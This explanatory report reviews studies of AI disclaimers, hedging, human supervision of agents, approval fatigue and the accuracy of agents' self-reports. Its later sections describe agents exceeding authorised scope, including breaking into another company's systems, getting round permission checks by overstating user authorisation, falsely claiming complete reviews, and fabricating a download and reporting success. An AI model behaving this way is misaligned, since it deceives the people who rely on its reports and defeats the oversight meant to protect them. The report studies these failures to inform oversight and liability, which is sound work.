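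AI models now give medical disclaimers much less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each model 500 medical questions three times. They looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional and could not replace one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022 in the study, included such a statement in 26.3% of its answers. The average for the four models from 2025 was 0.97%, and two of them, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

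The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, which leaves out any notice that a consumer app displays beside the chat. Studies with other definitions and prompts report far higher rates:

- *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found some form of disclaimer or referral in 99% of answers.
- *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, on hip X-rays, found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers and 60.0% of Claude's.
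- *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, on back pain, found them in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns* found more explicit and urgent referrals in the urgent cases, so the decline that Sharma and colleagues measured does not mean that models have stopped urging caution. Telling a patient to "go to an emergency department tonight" is more useful than saying "I am not a doctor."

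Calibrated trust depends more on whether warnings appear where the danger is. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers more often on high-risk medical images than on low-risk ones. But GPT-3.5 Turbo attached them to 80.7% of its answers about mental health and only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can lead to poisoning. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and its potentially harmful answers, so patients could hardly have used the disclaimers to tell which answers were dangerous.

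### Expressions of uncertainty

People rely less on an answer when the model expresses doubt about it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants in a trivia experiment could use a model's answer or look the answer up themselves. They relied on the model 4% of the time when it wrote "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of the time for "I am certain it's". No general disclaimer has had nearly as large an effect. Because people rely so heavily on answers that sound certain, a model that sounds certain when it is wrong can do a lot of damage.

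In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of uncertainty by asking 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could use the internet to check the answers. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

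When the AI hedged in the first person, people agreed with it less often (74.8% of the time, down from 80.9%) and got more final answers right (72.8%, up from 63.9%). Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but") had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who used ordinary web search without the AI got 74.2% right, so the hedged AI did not improve accuracy over web search alone.

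The result is surprising because Kim and colleagues had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check the answers. Participants reported searching the internet for about 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the others.

Random hedging would probably do harm if the AI were more accurate. A first-person hedge raised the share of people who answered correctly from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If those effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lower users' overall accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points (0.9 × 3.0 minus 0.1 × 8.4). Hedging would help only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why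 a developer can't simply attach "I'm not sure" to everything.

A hedge is more useful when it reflects the model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 participants and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants saw only the model's written explanation and estimated how likely it was to be correct.

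For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence contained information about their likely errors that their explanations did not include.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording. When they looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence moved closer to the model's real accuracy. This result does not show whether today's models can match their wording to their confidence by themselves.

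Even so, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most had no specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Someone using a shopping agent usually has a better alternative, because they can check the price on the shop's page or buy nothing.

Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues were also less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25. One thought the AI hedged to escape responsibility if it was wrong. A developer that bears none of the losses from mistakes therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a general notice that users soon stop noticing over hedges in individual answers.

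### Explanations and sources

Developers could instead have the AI explain itself and leave users to judge, but this can backfire. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

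A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can leave people worse off than no explanation. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that explanations produced after the fact have not given users well-founded trust, and that researchers should instead work on ways to verify a system's output.

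Training does not fully protect people from bad AI suggestions either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course could consult ChatGPT about six fictional patients. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether it helped. It does show that people who know a great deal about AI's failings can still follow a bad suggestion, which casts some doubt on the idea that a sentence in the terms puts users on guard.

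Sources are better than explanations at reducing misplaced reliance on AI. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

But people don't always open the source. Kim and colleagues recorded clicks on the AI's links for only about a third of answers, although participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked pages for about two-thirds. One participant said a link's title was enough if it seemed to agree with the AI. Someone buying through an AI agent might similarly see the shop's logo beside the order and assume that the price was right.

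### Warnings that help

A few warnings have improved people's judgement as well as making them more cautious. Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail while they used it to judge reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. An AI travel agent might similarly warn, "I often misjudge connection times at airports where you have to recheck your bags," which gives the user one thing to check and implies that the rest is reliable.

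In another experiment in their review, Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues had people compare cars using an AI search tool that sometimes got product details wrong. People relied less on the wrong details when the tool highlighted low-confidence ones. Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting, on the logic questions, and it lowered reliance on bad advice without significantly improving the ratio. The results may differ because a buyer can look up a doubtful measurement, while a reader can do little about a doubtful word in the middle of an argument.

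The successful warnings name a specific weakness, reach people while they can still act on it, and appear more often where errors are more likely. The payday lenders' message had the first two features, which may be why it succeeded where longer disclosures fail. "It can make mistakes" has none of the three features, although a reminder to check may still help new or occasional users.

The evidence for specific warnings is promising but limited. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared high-risk and low-risk subjects within one experiment, so nobody has shown that people become more careful just because they recognise a subject as error-prone. Most of the studies also recorded only whether people relied on the answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. This matters for liability because a user who doubted the agent, checked its work and missed the error behaved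 very differently from one who never checked, yet both would count as having relied on it.

### From answers to actions

A user can decide not to act on a bad answer, but an agent may have paid before the user reads anything. A warning therefore has to appear when the user sets up the agent or at a confirmation step. The user was asleep when the agent made the Davos promise, and would not have seen a warning shown at that moment.

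Users setting up an agent decide how much it may do as well as whether to trust it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) compares this to writing a program, since the user specifies which actions the agent may take, under what conditions and with how much freedom. A warning could succeed by persuading someone to lower a spending limit from $1,000 to $200, even if they kept delegating just as often. The measures used in the experiments on answers would not detect such a change in limits.

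*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) suggests that people may handle risk by using an AI assistant more carefully rather than less often. The paper ranked four operations on stored records by risk, from reading and creating, which can do little harm, to updating and deleting, which can destroy data. It had predicted that people would use the assistant less as the risk rose. It also cites a framework in which trust predicts delegation better than risk does. If so, a warning about danger that doesn't change people's trust may not change what they delegate.

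Agents also give users new kinds of reassurance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that experienced developers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A warning in the plan would probably get their attention, but it would cover only the risks visible at that stage.

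The best result for hedging depended on people checking the AI's answers, and people use agents partly to avoid that work. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues took a couple of minutes to check an answer with a search engine, but checking a holiday booking could mean repeating much of the agent's search. Participants in Bo's study had also worked out their own answers before they saw the advice, which few people do before they ask an agent to find a hotel.

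However, someone with $900 at risk may read more carefully than the participants in Bo and colleagues' study, who were paid a bonus of at most 26 cents for correct answers. Users would also learn something from real losses that they cannot learn from a warning, but expensive failures are rare, so users might not experience one before a failure that seriously harms them.

The weak results for general warnings probably carry over to agents, because a notice in the terms is even further from the harmful action than a notice under a chat window. The stronger results for specific warnings should carry over only if the agent stops and waits for a reply, because a user who is told "I couldn't confirm the delivery charge" can't stop a payment that goes through in the same second.

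A direct test would not be difficult. A developer could give one group of users the usual general notice and another group the agent's actual rate of overspending for the type of purchase they were about to delegate. It could then compare the groups' spending limits, approved orders and losses, separately for purchases where the agent is reliable and purchases where it is not. If the second group tightened its limits only where the agent was unreliable, that would be good evidence that the warning informed people.

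## Whether users can catch an agent's mistakes

A warning that makes a user look again prevents a loss only if the user then finds the mistake. Several rules about who pays assume that users can find mistakes. Target's terms make users responsible for reviewing what their agents do, and a jury that divides blame could count a careless approval against the user. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, though a shopping agent would probably not count as one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that such rules describe what overseers must do but barely address whether people can do it.

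In experiments, people supervising agents have missed between about a third and nearly nine-tenths of hidden mistakes, depending on the task and on what they could see on screen. Most of this evidence comes from coding and web research, not purchases.

### Silent failures in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied silent failures directly. The researchers gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but contained a silent defect, such as breaking a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

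Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a user who sincerely reports checking the code and finding it fine may have checked little of what mattered.

Few of the misses happened because participants did no extra checking. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread the evidence in five of these cases, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

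Generic checks fail because the user has to guess what might be wrong before they can look for it. In one task, the agent had to add up a club member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, someone who rereads a hotel confirmation can check the dates and the price without noticing that the agent ignored a request for step-free access.

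More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, a court has better reason to expect careful checking from an expert in the task than from someone who uses agents a lot. Running a technology company, for example, would not necessarily help Sebastian Heyneman check a sponsorship deal.

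After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions." Users of real agents seldom get such feedback, because a silent failure may never be discovered.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups contained 12 and 6 people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after a visible failure.

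The laboratory setting could have distorted the results in either direction. Participants had no money at stake, which may have made them less careful than someone buying a $900 chair. But they knew researchers were watching and wore glasses that recorded where they looked, which may have made them more careful.

### Errands on the web

The same problem appears in everyday errands. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The researchers used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that works in a web browser, and began by watching how people checked the agent's work.

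One errand was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Reviewing an agent's activity is also not much use if the log is wrong. In another errand, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but there were only two.

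Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Finding the aquarium's website, looking up prices and comparing the totals is a sensible way to do the job. A summary of those steps looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up.

Involving users while an agent plans and acts does not reliably prevent mistakes. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated errands, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent got the right result 54% of the time when people could do neither and 56% when they could do both, a difference that was not statistically significant.

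Having users approve each action clearly helped with only one errand, in which the agent often chose a trip itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people correct the agent's actions on that errand raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Three of the plans were perfect to begin with, and letting people edit them lowered the average quality of all three.

Being involved did not help people judge when to trust the agent either. Three of the errands began with flawed plans, and participants in a pilot study had rated all three errands as relatively risky. Among people who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% doubted that a flawed plan would work, depending on the errand and the group. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, so its success rates are out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason the mistakes in their plans would be easier to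 spot.

A confirmation step shows users what the agent is about to do, but not what it has left out. In the currency errand, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent carried out only one. All 64 people who could approve actions but not edit the plan ended up with the wrong result.

### How approval becomes a habit

If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 purchases, a user who checks every purchase will find about 999 correct ones for each mistake. Most people will reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked an AI system's work closely at first but stopped "once I know it is doing a good job."

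Frequent requests for approval can have the same effect, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone does not prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which the software never actually ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

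Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But neither fact changed during a session, so they do not explain why the testers got worse as it went on.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, perhaps because plans appear less often than technical commands and are easier to understand. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, though, rather than because they found an error.

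Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with about 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong, which could be a better use of their attention.

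Over time, people may lose the skills they need to check an agent's work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of skill loss an irony of automation, because the operator of an automated plant gets little practice but must take over when something unusual happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the same is happening with AI agents. For example, someone who has let an agent renew their insurance for five years may no longer know what a good policy looks like.

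### What supervisors overlook

Supervision can also narrow what people look at. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built imitation shopping, video and social media sites with 16 manipulative designs, such as a box ticked in advance or an extra item added to the basket. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

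Tang and colleagues write that people supervising the agent were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows better results in only ten, the same results in four and worse results in two. Both counts compare these supervisors with people working alone, not with the agent working alone.

In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those five tasks, people supervising it avoided the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, depending on the task. These percentages are rough, with only about 11 people supervising each task, but they cast doubt on the idea that a loss becomes the user's fault once the agent has asked, because the supervisors often made the wrong decision.

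Supervision helped partly because people became cautious. They often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, even if they had not recognised the manipulation. However, several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the page and realised they might be too small. A user's approval is therefore not evidence that they compared the agent's choice with the alternatives.

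### Careless and sensible shortcuts

Professionals also take shortcuts when overseeing agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents regularly, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they set limits beforehand, discussed a plan with it, gave it small pieces of work that were easier to test, and reviewed the result.

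Even that review was selective. Developers relied on the agent's plan and on test results, skimmed the changes for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit" to them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can read. Some developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Trusting the agent most on unfamiliar subjects is harder to defend, although people who don't know a subject would gain little from trying to check the agent's work. They would do better to limit what the agent can do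 or ask someone who knows the subject.

Whether skipping a check is careless depends on how long the check takes and how much money it is likely to save. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of wasting a $20 grocery order, and the user would catch 39% of such mistakes. Checking saves about 8 cents on average, which is not worth a minute of the user's time, valued at 30 cents. If the same percentages apply to $5,000 of flights, checking saves $19.50 on average and is worth up to about an hour.

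A rule that treated every unchecked purchase as the user's fault would make the sensible grocery shopper bear the loss along with the careless traveller. It would also remove much of the reason to use an agent, because checking its work takes time. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants took nearly four minutes to judge each answer, and many redid the task themselves to check it.

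When most people who try hard to find a mistake still miss it, the fact that a user missed it is poor evidence of carelessness. To show that the user was at fault, a developer would have to identify something a reasonable check would have revealed, such as a $900 total in large type next to the approval button.

### Designs that improve detection

The most reliable way to help users catch an agent's mistakes is to make silent failures visible. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily identified faulty code when a failed check pointed to the problem. For a purchase, software could compare the total with the user's limit and display "This costs $900, and your limit is $200." It could also enforce the limit by blocking the purchase, so the user wouldn't have to notice the mistake.

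Software cannot catch an agent's mistake when the correct answer depends on something only the user knows. In an aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two of 12 participants noticed. The agent could have helped by stating the assumption clearly.

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to present an agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest, about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the summary. Each design had its own set of three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

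The third study was less encouraging. The researchers compared Magentic-UI's usual record of steps with a version that added the list and linked it to the record. Average accuracy rose only from 73% with the usual record to 77% with the list added. Their figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either version, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

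With the new version, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks beside requirements may have contributed, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong.

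Asking for approval less often might also help, since Anthropic's testers did better before they had seen many requests. But Anthropic did not test whether people given fewer requests caught more dangerous commands.

### The cost comparison with measured catch rates

The earlier cost comparison for one million purchases assumed that a one-minute check catches 90% of mistakes. The table replaces the 90% with rates from the experiments and keeps everything else the same.

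| Share of mistakes caught | No precautions | Users check everything | Confirmation above $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (original assumption) | $700,000 | $370,000 | $135,000 |
| 70% (people shopping alone who noticed an extra item in the basket) | $700,000 | $510,000 | $275,000 |
| 54% (wrong answers from a web agent) | $700,000 | $622,000 | $387,000 |
| 39% (silent defects in code) | $700,000 | $727,000 | $492,000 |
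| 13.6% (dangerous commands) | $700,000 | $905,000 | $670,000 |
| 5% (dangerous commands after 50 or more requests) | $700,000 | $965,000 | $730,000 |

The confirmation step still costs less than checking everything, whatever share of mistakes users catch. But checking everything is now worse than doing nothing unless users catch at least 43% of mistakes, and they caught only 39% of the silent defects. The confirmation step is better than doing nothing as long as users catch more than about 9% of mistakes, but the tired testers did not catch that many.

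The same rate may not apply to both columns. Someone who checks everything sees 20 times as many purchases as someone who confirms only those above $200, and will probably become less attentive. A check may also take longer than a minute. If each check took four minutes and users caught 54% of mistakes, confirming only purchases above $200 would cost $432,000 in total, and checking everything would cost about $1.5 million.

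One earlier conclusion changes. When half of the losses came from small mistakes that the confirmation step would miss, checking everything was cheaper, at $370,000 compared with $450,000. If users catch only 39% of the mistakes they check for, the confirmation step is cheaper in that case too, at about $629,000 compared with $727,000. Checking everything would be cheaper only if users caught more than about 67%.

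None of these rates comes from people approving an agent's real purchases, and a wrong price is easier to see than a missing refund in code. A spending limit that the agent cannot exceed avoids this uncertainty. If the developer could build one for the same $50,000, and every costly mistake was a payment above the user's limit, the total cost would be $50,000 however little users checked.

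## Whether models can report their own abilities honestly

If users often miss an agent's mistakes, they have to rely on the agent to point them out. If the agent reported its abilities accurately, users could check only the doubtful tasks, and courts could divide a loss fairly based on what the agent had reported.

An agent can estimate before a task whether it will succeed, warn during the task that it is in trouble or about to go beyond what the user asked, and report afterward what it did and checked. In tests, models overestimate their chances of success, and their final reports often describe work that their logs show they did not do. Developers report large improvements in their newest models, but most independent tests cover slightly older ones.

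### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent's estimates of its chances of success are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. The estimates discriminate if they are higher for tasks the agent completes than for tasks it fails. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

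The Brier score, which appeared earlier as a total, depends on both. As an average over N tasks, with pᵢ for the stated chance of success on task i and oᵢ for the outcome (1 or 0), it is:

(1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and an agent that says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose three models attempt the same ten tasks and succeed at the same seven. The user has time to check five results and starts with the ones the model rated lowest.

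| Model | Stated chance of success | Discrimination | Brier score | Failures found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every task | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.5 on average |
| B | 100% for five tasks, 40% for the other five | 0.86 | 0.12 | 3 |
| C | 99% for the same five, 95% for the others | 0.86 | 0.27 | 3 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which task to check because they are all the same. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Model C is badly overconfident and has the worst score, yet its ratings point to all three failures, as Model B's do.

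A developer could fix Model C by studying its past results and replacing "95%" with "40%", but relabelling would not help Model A. So when a company announces better calibration, users may still have no better way to choose what to check. The distinction also matters for legal rules, because calibration is enough to set a price for covering losses across many tasks, but a warning can put a user on notice about a particular task only if the model's warnings separate the tasks it is likely to get wrong from the rest.

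### Before the task

Models tend to be overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports a test in which models read descriptions of command-line computer tasks and estimated their chance of success before attempting them. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2's average estimate was 13 percentage points above its success rate. The gaps for two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were 22 and 38 points. On the harder benchmark the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

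GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult tasks from real software projects. For each task, they asked separate copies of the same model how likely the attempt was to succeed. One copy saw only the problem and the existing code, while another also saw the finished fix.

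| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the fix | Discrimination before the fix | Discrimination after seeing the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The models were slightly worse at telling good work from bad when they saw the fix, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In one case, a copy that had not seen the fix named the main risk and estimated a 45% chance of success, while a copy that saw the plausible-looking fix estimated 82%. The fix failed. People who supervised a web agent made a similar error when they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

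An overconfident agent loses money by accepting jobs it can't do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts for small coding tasks. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its successes perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

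GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts despite its failures and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and earned more, mainly because it became more cautious rather than better at recognising which tasks it could do. All the models chose sensibly given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. These are old models, and Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the hidden reasoning of some others, so today's agents might choose better. The result still suggests that telling an agent about its past failures can make it more careful without making its warnings more informative.

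### During the task

If an agent becomes less confident as it works, that could be a useful time to stop and ask the user. Kaddour and colleagues asked for new estimates when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the work was done. Between the first and last of these points, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 47%. But the estimates fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would therefore interrupt successful tasks about as often as failing ones.

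By contrast, when Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 coding tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start.

Another signal is whether the agent is still within what the user authorised. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

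That is a large improvement, and an agent that stays within its limits is better than one that breaks them and reports it afterwards. However, the test measured what the model did, not whether it would tell the user about a doubtful step. Instructions for everyday errands are also vaguer than a list of authorised computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

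Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. Anthropic's monitoring also caught the model getting around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. False statements about permission are especially dangerous because they can defeat the control meant to protect the user.

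### After the task

Reports of finished work are the easiest capability signals to test, because researchers can check them against the agent's log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code for a payment service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full. In the prompts, the researchers also asked the models to explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

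In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unread. The table shows what the agents told the user in those runs for four of the twelve models.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
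| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

An agent's claim to have reviewed every file was therefore more likely to be false than true. Even if the agents made that claim in all 366 runs that covered every file, only 366 of 775 claims (47%) would have been true.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more (77%), but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. Honesty and reliability therefore need separate tests, because an agent can report honestly on poor work.

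Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and laborious because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The rates should not be applied to a single hotel booking, though they may be a fair guide to what happens when a user asks an agent to read 60 insurance policies. Dividing the work among several agents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

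False reports are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checks 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the logs. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it could support. In one conversation, the agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors because the new code discarded every instruction to create a table.

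The 37% figure includes long reports with only one wrong claim, so it does not mean that 37% of the jobs failed. But in a separate set of cases in which users had challenged a false claim, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

The evidence closest to everyday errands comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents which explicitly signalled completion reported success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models, and false reports were more common on easier tasks, where agents stopped after very little exploration. So users can't assume that an agent's report is reliable just because the task is simple.

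*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software and found that it almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. Some agents also fabricate evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that, when its download tool did not work, made up the file's contents, saved them and told the user that the download had succeeded.

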